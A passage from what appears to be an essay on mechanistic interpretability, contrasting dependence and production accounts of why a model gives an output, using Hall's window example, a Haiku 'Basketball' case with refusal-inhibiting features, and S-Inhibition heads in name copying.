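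Predicting a network's output requires knowing what the output depends on over a range of inputs. A list of the parts that contributed to an output, such as the driver and the relay, predicts it correctly only while the suppressor stays silent. The coarse algorithm does better and is enough for ordinary questions, but it fails when the network itself changes. If further training removed the middle unit, the releasing network would start answering questions about unfamiliar names, while the exciting network would stop answering altogether. The coarse algorithm predicts neither change. So someone who has to predict the effects of retraining or pruning a model needs to know whether a known name excites the output or releases it from suppression.

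Explanation uses both dependence and production, and Hall shows why with another window example. Suzy throws a rock at the window, Billy runs to stop her but trips, and the window breaks. If someone asks what led up to the breaking, the answer is Suzy's throw, and it would be strange to mention that Billy tripped. If someone asks why the window broke given that Billy had set out to stop her, the answer is that he tripped, and "because Suzy threw a rock" would be misleading. "Why did the window break?" can express either question.

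The question of why Haiku answered "Basketball" can likewise mean two things. Someone may want to know where the word came from, which the features specific to Michael Jordan and what they excite would explain. Or they may want to know why the model answered at all, given that it declines by default, which the features that inhibit the refusal would explain. Researchers who trace the source of an output's content, such as a false statement or a memorised passage of private text, are asking the first kind of question. The production account is the better guide for such questions, and a record of which components added what to the output comes close to an answer.

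Even so, such a record can miss part of what determined the content. The S-Inhibition Heads send no information about "Mary", but they help determine which name the model copies. "Where did 'Mary' come from?" and "Why 'Mary' rather than 'John'?" therefore have different answers. This matters when a model has memorised private text. Strengthening whatever suppresses the text may keep it out of the model's replies, but the text would still be stored in the model, and anything that disabled the suppression could make it reappear.
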